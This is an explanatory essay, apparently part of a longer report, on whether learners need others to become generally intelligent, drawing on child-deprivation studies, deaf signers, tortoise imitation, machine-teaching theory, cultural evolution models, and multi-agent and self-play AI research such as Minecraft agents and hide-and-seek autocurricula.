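The best human evidence comes from Romania, where many abandoned children grew up in state institutions. Earlier studies had compared adopted children with those who stayed behind, but families may have chosen the healthier ones. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) reports that researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons. They then drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster care and 68 to stay in the institutions. Hardly any government foster care existed, so the researchers recruited 56 foster families themselves. The children placed with these families were 21 months old on average when they moved.

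Humphreys, King and colleagues retested 95 of these children at 18 and reported the results in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022). Both papers also give scores for children from the same city who had always lived with their families. The researchers used a different test at each age, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Average score | 3½ years | 4½ years | 18 years |
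|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

Foster care therefore raised scores by about eight or nine points, and the benefit remained more than thirteen years after the trial ended. The true effect of leaving an institution is probably larger, because the comparison group included all 68 children assigned to stay, and only 20 of them were still in institutions by the age of four and a half.

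The gap between either group and the children who had never been in an institution is much wider, but it is harder to interpret because children were not placed in institutions at random. For example, the institutionalised children weighed about 570 grams less at birth, so some of their difficulties may have begun before the neglect.

Children who moved earlier tended to do better. At four and a half, those placed before age two scored about 85 on average, compared with about 72 for those placed after two and a half. But the later group had only eight children, and Nelson and colleagues could not establish whether recovery became harder after a definite age.

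These children lived with many others of their own age and had far more company than Hayy did on his island. According to Nelson and colleagues, they had too few adults who responded to them and too little variety in what they could see, hear and think about. Everyone in an institution might eat, sleep and use the toilet on the same schedule. A defender of the social view could reply that being near other toddlers is no substitute for an adult who notices what a child wants and responds, as in Vygotsky's example of the baby who learns to point.

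Humphreys and colleagues have some evidence for this reply. Observers' ratings of the quality of each child's care in early childhood statistically accounted for 49% of the effect of foster care on IQ at 18. How securely a child was attached to a caregiver at three and a half accounted for 71%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Height, weight, head size, motor development and the children's hormonal response to stress did not explain the effect. But the quality of care was not randomized within each group, and Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out better food or schools. They also couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from affection and how much from activities that made the children think.

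The results are less clear for particular abilities than for the overall score. Foster care improved verbal comprehension by 11 points and processing speed by about 8. The estimated gains in perceptual reasoning (6 points) and working memory (8 points) could have been due to chance. Language may have benefited most, as one would expect if the foster parents talked to the children more, but all four estimates were positive, and a larger sample might have confirmed them all.

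These findings show that very poor care leaves people far behind, on average, in abilities they use for all sorts of problems, but not what would happen to a child with no human contact. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so a score of 65 indicates a serious disadvantage among human beings, not the absence of general intelligence. Foster care improved thinking, and MDedge's *Family placement better for deprived kids than institutions* (2023) reports that children assigned to it also had better physical outcomes and less severe psychiatric symptoms.

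### Families without a shared language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of those parents can't sign. Such a child may have a loving family, toys and friends next door but hardly any language she can take in. Her case lets researchers study a lack of language apart from a lack of care and company, whereas children in the Romanian institutions were deprived of all three.

Theory of mind tends to suffer in deaf children who learn spoken language late. Lecture notes from UC Irvine summarise a 2003 study by de Villiers and de Villiers in which such children had normal IQs and were socially active, but were well behind on false-belief tests like the one about Sally's marble. They were just as far behind when the test used hardly any words, so they weren't simply failing to understand the question. The best predictor of success was whether a child could produce sentences such as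 "she thought the marble was in the basket", which can be true even if the part after "thought" is false.

Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until new schools brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils began to develop one, and younger children learned it and made it richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, followed signers of both generations for two years. Adults who had learned the early form as children used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and failed a false-belief test that required little language. The younger signers did much better. By the end of the study, some of the older signers had improved at the test as their language improved.

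The older signers had lived among other people for decades, so if social interaction were enough for theory of mind, they should have passed long before. Pyers and Senghas conclude that language contributes something "over and above social experience". That counts against the simplest version of Bolotta and Dumas's premise, in which interaction itself builds theory of mind. It fits a more specific version, in which interaction matters because it lets people learn language, since a person who had always been alone would have had no one to learn it from. The improvement in adults also suggests that the effects of missing out in childhood need not be permanent.

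The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns that false-belief tests cover only part of theory of mind. The adults in Nicaragua may therefore have lacked a way to reason about beliefs without being generally poor at understanding people.

Language also affects some abilities that have nothing to do with other minds. In a later study, signers with less developed ways of describing locations had more trouble with tasks about where things were in a room. According to Discover's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, Pyers thinks these tasks require mental skills that depend on having some language, no matter which. This is probably the strongest evidence here that a lack of company could harm general problem-solving, although the harm would come through language. It falls far short of showing that a person without language can't solve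 problems, and the children de Villiers and de Villiers tested had normal IQs despite their delay.

The outcome for language is the least surprising of the three. The Nicaraguan children created a language without an adult to teach them, but they needed one another to do so, because a child alone would have had little reason to try.

### Tortoises that copy

If social skills develop only through social interaction, an animal with no upbringing should not be able to learn from others. Red-footed tortoises are a good test because they hatch from unguarded eggs and, according to *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It "Matters" to Them*, have no period of social development in the wild.

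Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning in a non-social reptile*, put food behind a fence that a tortoise had to walk round. According to AnimalWise's *Social Learning in Tortoises* (2012), tortoises that had not seen a demonstration went up to the fence next to the food and never found the way round. Every tortoise that had watched a trained one walk round the fence succeeded at least twice, and two succeeded on their first attempt. A later review, *Cold-blooded culture*, reports that they had learned something general about the task rather than one particular route, so they weren't just following a trail.

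Wilkinson suggests in Science News' *Tortoise see, tortoise do* that watching a neighbour may be just another way for any good learner to pick up clues. The biologist Louis Lefebvre argues similarly in McGill University's *Antisocial tortoises learn from each other* (2010) that information in the environment is information whether or not an animal supplies it. If they are right, a solitary agent that met others could learn from them with the abilities it already had. The tortoises are only weak evidence for this, because walking round a fence to reach food is much simpler than working out what somebody believes, and nobody has established how the tortoises did it. They also show how useful a demonstrator can be, since none of the tortoises without one reached the food.

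### From infants to other kinds of agent

Even if human infants need responsive company to become good at solving problems, whether a machine would need it too depends on why infants do. Nelson and colleagues write that a normal brain requires an "expectable" environment, including responsive caregivers, language and patterned light. A species can come to depend on anything that almost all its young encounter, because there is no selection pressure for a substitute. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that infants deprived of visual input can have lasting problems with their sight. A camera needs no such early exposure, so infants' need for company may not carry over to machines either.

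The need for caregivers could be a similar fact about how human brains develop. Octopuses and tortoises don't need them. Even closely related species may differ. The anti-vivisection group AAVS claims in its *Maternal Deprivation Report* that many detailed findings from rhesus monkeys don't hold for pigtail monkeys, another macaque. AAVS has a reason to stress the limits of such experiments, but it accepts that deprivation generally does severe harm.

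A learning machine, like an infant, begins with little knowledge and develops through what it encounters, which is a fair reason not to dismiss the human evidence altogether. If children in institutions fell behind because they had too little to see, hear and think about, a learning machine in a bare environment should fall behind as well, though a richer environment might fix this with or without other agents in it. If the children fell behind because they lacked a secure relationship with a caregiver, the result would apply only to machines that had something like a need for security.

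Bolotta and Dumas's own plans for machines rely less on social upbringing than one might expect. For example, they propose giving an artificial agent an "attention schema", a model of what it is attending to that helps it control its attention. They expect the agent to use the same model to track what others are attending to and predict their behavior. They cite an experiment in which such a schema greatly improved an agent's performance on a simple task of sensing and moving. An engineer could build the schema into an agent that had never met another, and it would be useful even while the agent was alone. But the agent would still have to meet others to find out whether its predictions about them were accurate.

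## What does a learner gain from having others to learn from?

None of the tortoises that tried the fence without a demonstration reached the food, but all of those that had watched another tortoise did. How much a learner gains from others depends on the problem, and we can calculate the gain for some simple problems.

### A lock and a beach

Suppose a lock takes 20 turns, each left or right, and opens only if all 20 are correct. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so someone guessing at random needs that many tries on average. A learner who watches another person open the lock needs to observe only 20 turns.

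Guessing takes so long because a failed try reveals almost nothing. The lock stays closed whether a person gets 19 of the 20 choices right or none. If it clicked after each correct turn, she would need only about 30 turns, because she would get about ten choices wrong and correct each one immediately. A demonstration would then save her about ten turns instead of a million tries.

Suppose a row of 1,000 stakes runs up a beach, and a learner wants to know which two the highest tide reaches between. If she sees stakes at random, with repeats, she needs about 1,500 draws on average to see both stakes next to the boundary, 500 to see either one and 1,000 more to see the other. If she can choose which stakes to check, she can find the boundary in 10 checks by starting in the middle and halving the remaining stretch each time. A teacher who knows the answer needs to show her only two stakes, the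 last wet one and the first dry one.

| Way of learning | Lock | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses or random examples | about 1,048,576 tries | about 1,500 examples |
| Well-planned experiments | about 524,000 tries | 10 checks |
| Help from someone who knows | 1 demonstration | 2 examples |

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the same contrast for a boundary on a continuous line. It adds that a teacher never needs more than two examples, however precisely the learner has to place the boundary, because the teacher can put the examples as close to it as she likes.

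On the beach, most of the improvement comes from planning, which a solitary learner can do for herself. She can test her ideas in the sea and get results as reliable as a teacher's answers. With the lock, planning only saves her from repeating failed guesses. A solitary learner is therefore at a much greater disadvantage when success depends on a long sequence of steps and she gets no sign that the first few are right.

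### How many examples does a teacher need?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the idea of a helpful teacher into a measure called the teaching dimension. It applies to a class C of possible answers, or concepts:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over T in T(c) of |T|)

T(c) contains all the sets of labelled examples that fit the concept c and no other concept in the class, and |T| is the number of examples in a set. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest such set for the concept that needs the most examples. It is 2 for the beach and 1 for the lock, where one successful sequence rules out all the others.

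The definition has to rule out prearranged codes. A teacher and a learner could agree beforehand that pointing to stake 437 means the boundary comes just after it, and one example would then always be enough. Goldman and Kearns therefore require the examples to lead any learner to the right answer, as long as she accepts only answers that fit those examples.

Even a perfect teacher can be of little help. Suppose the lock might be broken, so that no sequence opens it. Adding this one possibility raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,048,576, because to prove by example that the lock is broken, the teacher would have to try every sequence in front of the learner. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class is as hard to teach as this, removing a single concept brings the teaching dimension down to 1.

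In ordinary life, the teacher would tell the learner in one sentence that the lock is broken, but the learner would have to trust her.

### Teachers who know their pupils

Real teachers don't always choose the examples that this theory recommends. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, reports that when people taught which objects can be grasped, none started with borderline cases. In a simpler task involving lines, 56% did. Zhu shows that both choices can be sensible. Objects differ in many ways, so a pupil who sees two objects of nearly the same size may conclude that colour is the important difference. She is less likely to make this mistake with a pebble and a house, because their sizes differ so much.

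The best examples also depend on how the pupil learns. Suppose she has to learn that an hour of rain raises a stream by 2 cm, but she believes only half of what a single example suggests. If the teacher shows her a rise of 2 cm after an hour of rain, she will conclude that the rate is 1 cm an hour. A teacher who knows this can show her a rise of 4 cm instead, and she will correctly conclude that it is 2 cm. Zhu and colleagues give the general version for ridge regression, a statistical method that shrinks its estimates towards zero.

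A teacher who doesn't know how cautious a pupil is can find out by asking her for a prediction, then choose the next example accordingly. A book can't adjust its examples to the reader, so this is a benefit of interaction. Interaction also gives a dishonest teacher more power. Zhu and colleagues treat some attacks on computer systems as a form of teaching. For example, someone who knows how a spam filter learns can send it emails designed to train it to let spam through.

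### Live speakers and recordings

Studies of infants provide evidence that a live teacher can matter. Between 6 and 12 months, babies become much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds. Native Mandarin speakers read to one group and played with toys in front of them in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Another group had similar sessions in English.

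The researchers then trained the infants to turn their heads when a repeated Mandarin syllable changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After about five hours with the speakers, the Mandarin group did about as well as infants raised hearing Mandarin in Taiwan.

Two more groups received recordings of the same speakers and materials, one on video and the other as sound alone. They heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 for the live group, but did no better than the infants who had heard only English. Kuhl said in a University of Washington announcement that infants can learn these sounds quickly, "but only if the language is produced by a human".

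However, the infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at about 3.5 for the live group, 2.8 for the video group and 1.5 for the audio-only group. The video group paid more attention than the audio-only group but didn't learn more, which is some evidence that attention doesn't fully explain the difference in learning. But neither group paid as much attention as the live group, and only 10 to 15 infants in each group finished the experiment.

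Kuhl and colleagues also describe young songbirds that learned recorded songs when they could play them by pressing a key. Pressing a key involves no other bird, so active participation may have been what mattered for these birds. Infants can learn some things from recordings too. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after watching daily videos for three weeks, and infants who heard a CD of foreign music at home regained sensitivity to its rhythms.

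Language may be harder to learn this way. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes deaf parents who tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. A television doesn't name what a child is looking at or wait for an answer. But this evidence is about young children, and it doesn't show that recordings lack the necessary information. An adult could learn to open the lock from a film just as well as from a live demonstration.

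### Knowledge that outlasts its discoverers

Other people can also pass on knowledge that none of them could have found alone. Cumulative culture is the build-up of such knowledge over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, though not the rivalry-driven one Humphrey describes. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately enough to preserve it, and the next person improves on that version. Chimpanzees learn from one another too, but Tomasello thinks they lose improvements because they copy less faithfully.

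In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Just boiling the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent most immediate illness, but people who ate it every day could still develop serious symptoms years later. A sensible person who tried leaving out steps would probably conclude that most of them were unnecessary.

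Learning to process cassava by trial and error is harder than opening a lock that gives no sign of progress, because the cassava seems safe to eat before all the steps are done. Henrich concludes that people are better off copying the whole procedure without understanding it, and that the procedure itself developed without anyone working out why it was necessary.

He also describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern, which they ate after removing a substance that is harmful in large amounts. The explorers ate it without the full preparation, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had as much general intelligence as most people, but they needed particular knowledge faster than they could discover it.

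In 2004, Henrich proposed a model of how the number of learners affects cultural knowledge. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better. The average level of skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is 7 and β is 1, skill increases only if there are more than about 616 learners. A population of 1,000 gains about 0.5 in skill each generation, and one of 100 loses about 1.8.

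Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania apparently lost some complex tools after rising seas separated them from Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence doesn't support population size as a general explanation for such changes. Even if Henrich is right, the losses in his model come from passing skills to a new generation, so they wouldn't affect a single learner that never died or forgot.

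### When too many people copy

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying does not always help a group. Suppose the people of a fishing village can find the best fishing ground by searching. Fish from this ground are worth 10 points a year, and fish from anywhere else are worth nothing. Searching subtracts 4 points, so everyone who searches ends up with 6. The fish move to a new ground in one year out of ten, on average.

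A villager who copies what somebody did last year loses no points to searching. If everyone else searches, she goes to the right place nine times out of ten and averages 9 points. Other people notice her success and start copying too. As more people copy, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, some of whom still visit a ground that the fish left years ago. With these numbers, the advantage disappears when five sixths of the village copies. Copiers are then right 60% of the time and average 6 points, the same as searchers.

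Copying spreads because it benefits those who do it, but the villagers are on average no better off than before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox.

The paradox disappears if people copy more selectively. Suppose every villager tries last year's ground first and searches only if there are no fish. If the failed attempt loses them no points, they get 10 points in nine years out of ten and 6 in the other, an average of 9.6. This works because the villagers, unlike the people who prepare cassava, can quickly tell whether what they copied has succeeded.

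Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested a much wider range of strategies by holding a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. Each simulated agent could perform any of 100 behaviours once it had learned them, and the behaviours had different payoffs that sometimes changed. In each round, an agent could make one of three moves:

- **Innovate:** learn the exact payoff of a behaviour it didn't know.
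- **Observe:** learn, with possible errors, what another agent was doing and how well it paid.
- **Exploit:** perform a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff.

Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. Those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. The organisers received 104 strategies, matched them in pairs and entered the best ten in a final.

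The winner, a strategy called discountmachine, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing. This surprised the organisers, because observing used up a turn just as innovating did, was less accurate and, in the first stage, failed to add a new behaviour 53% of the time.

Copying worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so a copier got a behaviour that another agent had already chosen over others, while an innovator got a random one. If a random behaviour in the tournament was worth 1 point on average, the better of two was worth 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. When Rendell and colleagues removed this advantage, copiers did badly. The agents being copied weren't trying to teach, and they couldn't communicate with or identify the copiers, so the copiers benefited from information more than from interaction.

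The winner also trusted old information less. It estimated the value of a behaviour it had learned about i rounds ago as:

expected payoff = w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i)

In this formula, w is the remembered payoff, m is the average payoff of all behaviours, and p is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round. For a payoff of 10 remembered from five rounds ago, an average of 1 and a p of 0.1, the formula gives an expected payoff of about 6.3.

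Rogers's argument partly holds. Strategies that did well in the tournament tended to have lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used them. Populations made up entirely of copiers could get new behaviours only through copying errors, and without errors they couldn't keep their payoffs high. Copiers could do very well in mixed populations, where they relied on other agents to innovate. When Rendell and colleagues altered discountmachine so that it learned only by innovating, it finished last.

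### Machines that learn by watching

Artificial agents can also learn from others, though many need special training to do it. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) also trained reinforcement learning agents to predict what they would see next. When an expert is present, this encourages an agent to pay attention to what the expert does.

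*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in simulated 3D worlds to copy whoever was with it. After training, it could follow a person through a task it had never seen and remember what to do, without further changes to its network. The training used no human data, so an agent can acquire the ability to learn from people without encountering any during training.

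These early demonstrations used fairly simple tasks. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried a harder one, a simplified relative of the game Minecraft with 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as eating a cow, while others require several earlier steps, such as collecting materials and building a crafting table before making a pickaxe. The researchers trained new agents alongside an expert and measured learning with a score adapted from Bhoopchand and colleagues:

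CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's average number of achievements. The three A terms are the learner's averages when it can see the expert throughout each game (full), for only the first 50 steps of each game (half), or never (solo). A positive score means seeing the expert helped.

Learners that never saw the expert averaged 15.44 achievements. Those that always saw it averaged 14.44, or 15.44 when they also had to predict other agents. The scores were −0.056 without this task and −0.010 with it, both within the margin of error (about 0.08) of zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods have little ability to learn from experts in this world.

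But the experiment could hardly have shown anything else. The expert averaged only 15.84 achievements, so a learner that copied it perfectly would have scored about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The researchers also left the expert in the solo learners' world, invisible to them but still building things they could use.

In a separate comparison without experts, agents trained in groups of four had about the same overall score as agents trained alone, but they were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools. When an agent used a crafting table, it had built that table itself less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if it had picked among the four agents' tables at random. Using another agent's table saves the wood needed to build one. No agent was rewarded for helping the others,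 and a table would have been just as useful if it had already been in the environment.

Agents rewarded for keeping one another in view learned to follow each other but reached fewer achievements, perhaps because they explored less.

A solitary agent can go much further with more practice. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Matthews and others in which an agent playing the single-player version reached about 90% of the achievements after a billion steps, ten times as many as Ye and colleagues used.

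### Diamonds with and without demonstrations

In Minecraft, researchers can compare learning with human examples to learning without them. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make progressively better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. Random actions almost never complete this sequence.

In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Video PreTraining (VPT). They paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer players' actions from video. With this network, they labeled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained an agent to imitate the players. After further training by reinforcement learning, the agent could find diamonds and make tools from them. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning achieved almost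 nothing.

Three years later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their program DreamerV3 had collected diamonds without any human examples. It learns to predict what will happen in the game and practises in imagined sequences of events. (One of its authors was Timothy Lillicrap, who had won the copying tournament with Daniel Cownden.)

Finding diamonds therefore does not require human demonstrations, even though they made it possible three years earlier. However, DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. It could craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to use the mouse, and Hafner and colleagues made blocks break faster. They also gave it a reward for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond, which made Minecraft more like the lock that clicks. People who knew how to get a diamond chose those steps, so DreamerV3 still had some help from others.

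VPT's reinforcement learning also included rewards for intermediate steps, but these weren't enough without the videos. DreamerV3 therefore probably succeeded partly because it had a better way of learning. Better learning methods can reduce the need for demonstrations, as planning does on the beach.

Neither program learned by interacting with people. VPT learned from recordings of players who had no idea it would exist. In late 2025, Hafner and colleagues went further with Dreamer 4, which used about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to learn to get diamonds without practising in the real game.

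### Taking other people's word for it

Most people know that China has more than a billion inhabitants through testimony, which means accepting something because somebody says or writes it. One argument for the social view is that any general AI would also have to rely on testimony. In the game of Go, a player can see everything it needs to know on the board, but an agent in the world can't observe most facts for itself and has to learn them from those who did.

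Testimony is only a convenience for many facts, because an agent with enough time could check them itself, for example by travelling to China and counting the people there. But it can't learn what someone dreamed last night or promised a friend forty years ago unless somebody tells it. An agent whose goals depend on such facts therefore needs other people to learn from. These facts matter mainly for dealing with people, though, and an agent doesn't need them for a task like building a bridge.

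Testimony also demands more social intelligence than other kinds of social learning. An agent can use a table without knowing who built it. But a learner who is told that a lock is broken has to judge whether the speaker has tried it and whether she has a reason to lie, because someone who believes everything is easy to mislead.

A second argument is that human generality comes largely from absorbing what others know. People in the Stone Age had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years, but they could solve far fewer kinds of problems than an educated person today. If general intelligence means being able to achieve many goals, education makes people more generally intelligent, and much of the difference between us and our ancestors is due to what we learn from other people.

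Some who make this argument infer that an AI might absorb everything people know and then progress as slowly as people did in the Stone Age. But somebody had to discover what everyone else absorbed, and Stone Age people invented sewing needles and bows. Their progress was slow because discovery is hard for people with short lives and few records, so it isn't evidence that general intelligence can only absorb knowledge.

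A third argument is that an AI would need less from others because it need not die. A post by the Foresight Institute lists three advantages that the scientific community has over an individual scientist. The community can go on forever, it can grow, and its members approach problems with different biases, so one may succeed where another fails. A machine could have the first two by itself if it kept its memory and added computing power. It might have the third if it deliberately tried different approaches, though it could still have blind spots that an independent thinker wouldn't share.

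A machine could also run many copies of itself. If a thousand copies guess at a thousand identical locks, one of them will succeed after about 1,000 rounds on average, and the others can use its answer. Whether this counts as social learning depends on whether we regard the copies as a thousand agents or as one, but that choice doesn't affect how quickly the locks open.

However, time and computing power can't replace every demonstration. An agent making one try every ten seconds without stopping would open the 20-choice lock in about four months. With 60 choices, it would need around 365 billion years, while a demonstration would take only 60 observations.

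But nobody else could have found the 60 choices by guessing either. If people learned something without a teacher, as they did with fire and the tides, they must have had enough clues or luck, and a solitary agent that lived long enough might have them too. The exceptions are sequences that somebody made up. The person who set the lock can demonstrate it because she chose the combination. An agent that was always alone also couldn't discover passwords, people's names or the words of a language, however long it studied nature.

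## Do artificial agents become more general by competing and cooperating?

A learner can improve by competing against someone who knows no more than they do. Two beginners who play chess only with each other, without a teacher or a book, both get better because each has to cope with whatever the other discovers. Some researchers at DeepMind think artificial agents could become generally intelligent in a similar way.

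*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a solitary version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much of it as possible. The best plan is to fill the edge, which takes 72 stones and surrounds the other 289 points. Once she finds this plan, she has nothing left to learn. But if someone else places a white stone after each of hers, the white stones get in her way and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

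Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a solitary learner can keep becoming more intelligent only if something supplies more environments. Researchers usually build these slowly by hand. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They suggest that life on Earth solved it because every species is part of the environment of others. For example, early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the air, and many later organisms came to depend on it.

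Go is an unusually easy puzzle when played alone, whereas mathematics can also be done alone and never runs out of problems. The argument is stronger as a claim about learners, which may stop improving even when many hard problems remain.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that competing and cooperating make agents more general by giving them new data to learn from. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. In a small, unchanging world, it finds a rewarding routine and repeats it, which gives it nothing new to learn from. In a large world, the most rewarding behaviour may be so elaborate that the agent will almost never produce it by accident. Other learners help with both problems because they keep changing what the agent observes.

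One of their examples fits the social view less well. They point out that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. But the surprise came from how light behaves, not from another agent. Someone working alone with a lamp and a card could have seen the same pattern, given a reason to try the experiment.

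### How an autocurriculum works

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another. Leibo and colleagues use "challenge" to mean a change in how well one way of acting works compared with others. Suppose two children play hide-and-seek in the same garden every day. The hider does well behind the shed until the seeker learns to look there first. A hider who cares only about staying hidden will then climb a tree. Checking the shed stops working, and the seeker has to learn to look up.

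The two children explored the garden without setting out to, because each did what worked best and that kept changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Researchers usually treat exploration and exploitation as a trade-off, since trying new things takes time away from doing what already works.

The challenges also tend to have about the right difficulty. Many training methods compare several attempts at one task and reinforce whatever the better attempts did. If a learner wins with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a win and a loss is:

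1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

Against an equally good opponent, p is 0.5 and the chance is over 99%. Against an opponent that the learner beats once in a hundred games, the chance is about 8%, so most sets of eight games contain no wins to compare with the losses. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the same point about a beginner who trains only against a grandmaster. In self-play, a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is nearly always about as good as it is.

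Cooperation can produce a sequence of challenges too. If a village shares a fishing ground, each villager gains by catching more, but if they all do, there are soon hardly any fish. The villagers can agree to fine anyone who overfishes, but each would rather leave the watching and fining to somebody else. They can pay a watchman, but then somebody has to make sure he does his job. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such dilemma always creates another. They cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource, but this punishment is only an early step in the sequence.

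### Where the challenges run out

Competition can lead players back to challenges they have already faced. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player always shows rock, the other has a reason to learn paper. The first player then has a reason to learn scissors, and the second to return to rock. Each step is a real challenge, but after three steps the challenge is to beat rock again. Programs can fall into the same cycle in more complex games if they forget how to beat old strategies. Successful self-play programs therefore usually practise against a large and varied set of their earlier versions.

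Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe a further limit of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. There are many ways to play badly, so a mediocre player meets varied opponents. Only a few strategies survive near the top, and these beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a skilled player stops having new experiences. Copying doesn't solve this, because an agent can imitate only what others already do. And if discovery takes a lot of effort, copiers may replace discoverers, as they did in Rogers's fishing village.

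They conclude that current multi-agent algorithms still fail at "compounding innovation", in which discoveries build on earlier discoveries. They propose combining competition with lasting relationships and with groups that coordinate their members, as human societies do. This proposal is a conjecture based largely on biology.

Leibo and colleagues are also cautious. They ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety and answer, "Perhaps not." Other animals also compete and cooperate, but they haven't developed anything like human technology. They suggest that humans differ because a long cultural memory keeps them from repeatedly learning and unlearning the same things. If so, other agents supply the challenges, but solutions accumulate because of memory, and a solitary machine could also have a very good memory.

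Most experiments have used either pure competition or fixed teams. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tried something in between. They gave each simulated agent a set of genes and rewarded it partly for the success of others, in proportion to the genes they shared. If helping costs the helper c and gives the other agent b, an agent that shares a fraction h of its genes with the other should help when:

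h × b > c

A network of 64 agents learned to behave this way. Rosseau and colleagues hope the same rewards would start an arms race of strategies in a richer world, but in the simple exchanges they tested, the agents settled into stable patterns. This is the kind of stagnation Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues worry about.

### Go, boxes and ramps

The best-known success of self-play is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started from random play, with the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Leibo and colleagues report that it rediscovered some standard sequences of moves that human players had worked out, and later abandoned a few of them for new variations. So in a game as deep as Go, self-play can keep producing discoveries for a long time.

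But AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and skill gained in this way can be fragile even within one game. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat Wang's program. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) attributes such weaknesses to the single goal of winning, which encourages a program to explore only strategies that soon help it win.

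Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, looked for more varied skills in a simulated physical setting. Their agents played hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders scored a point for each moment that all of them were out of view and lost one otherwise, and seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

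At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before play began. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't expected. The hiders responded by locking every box.

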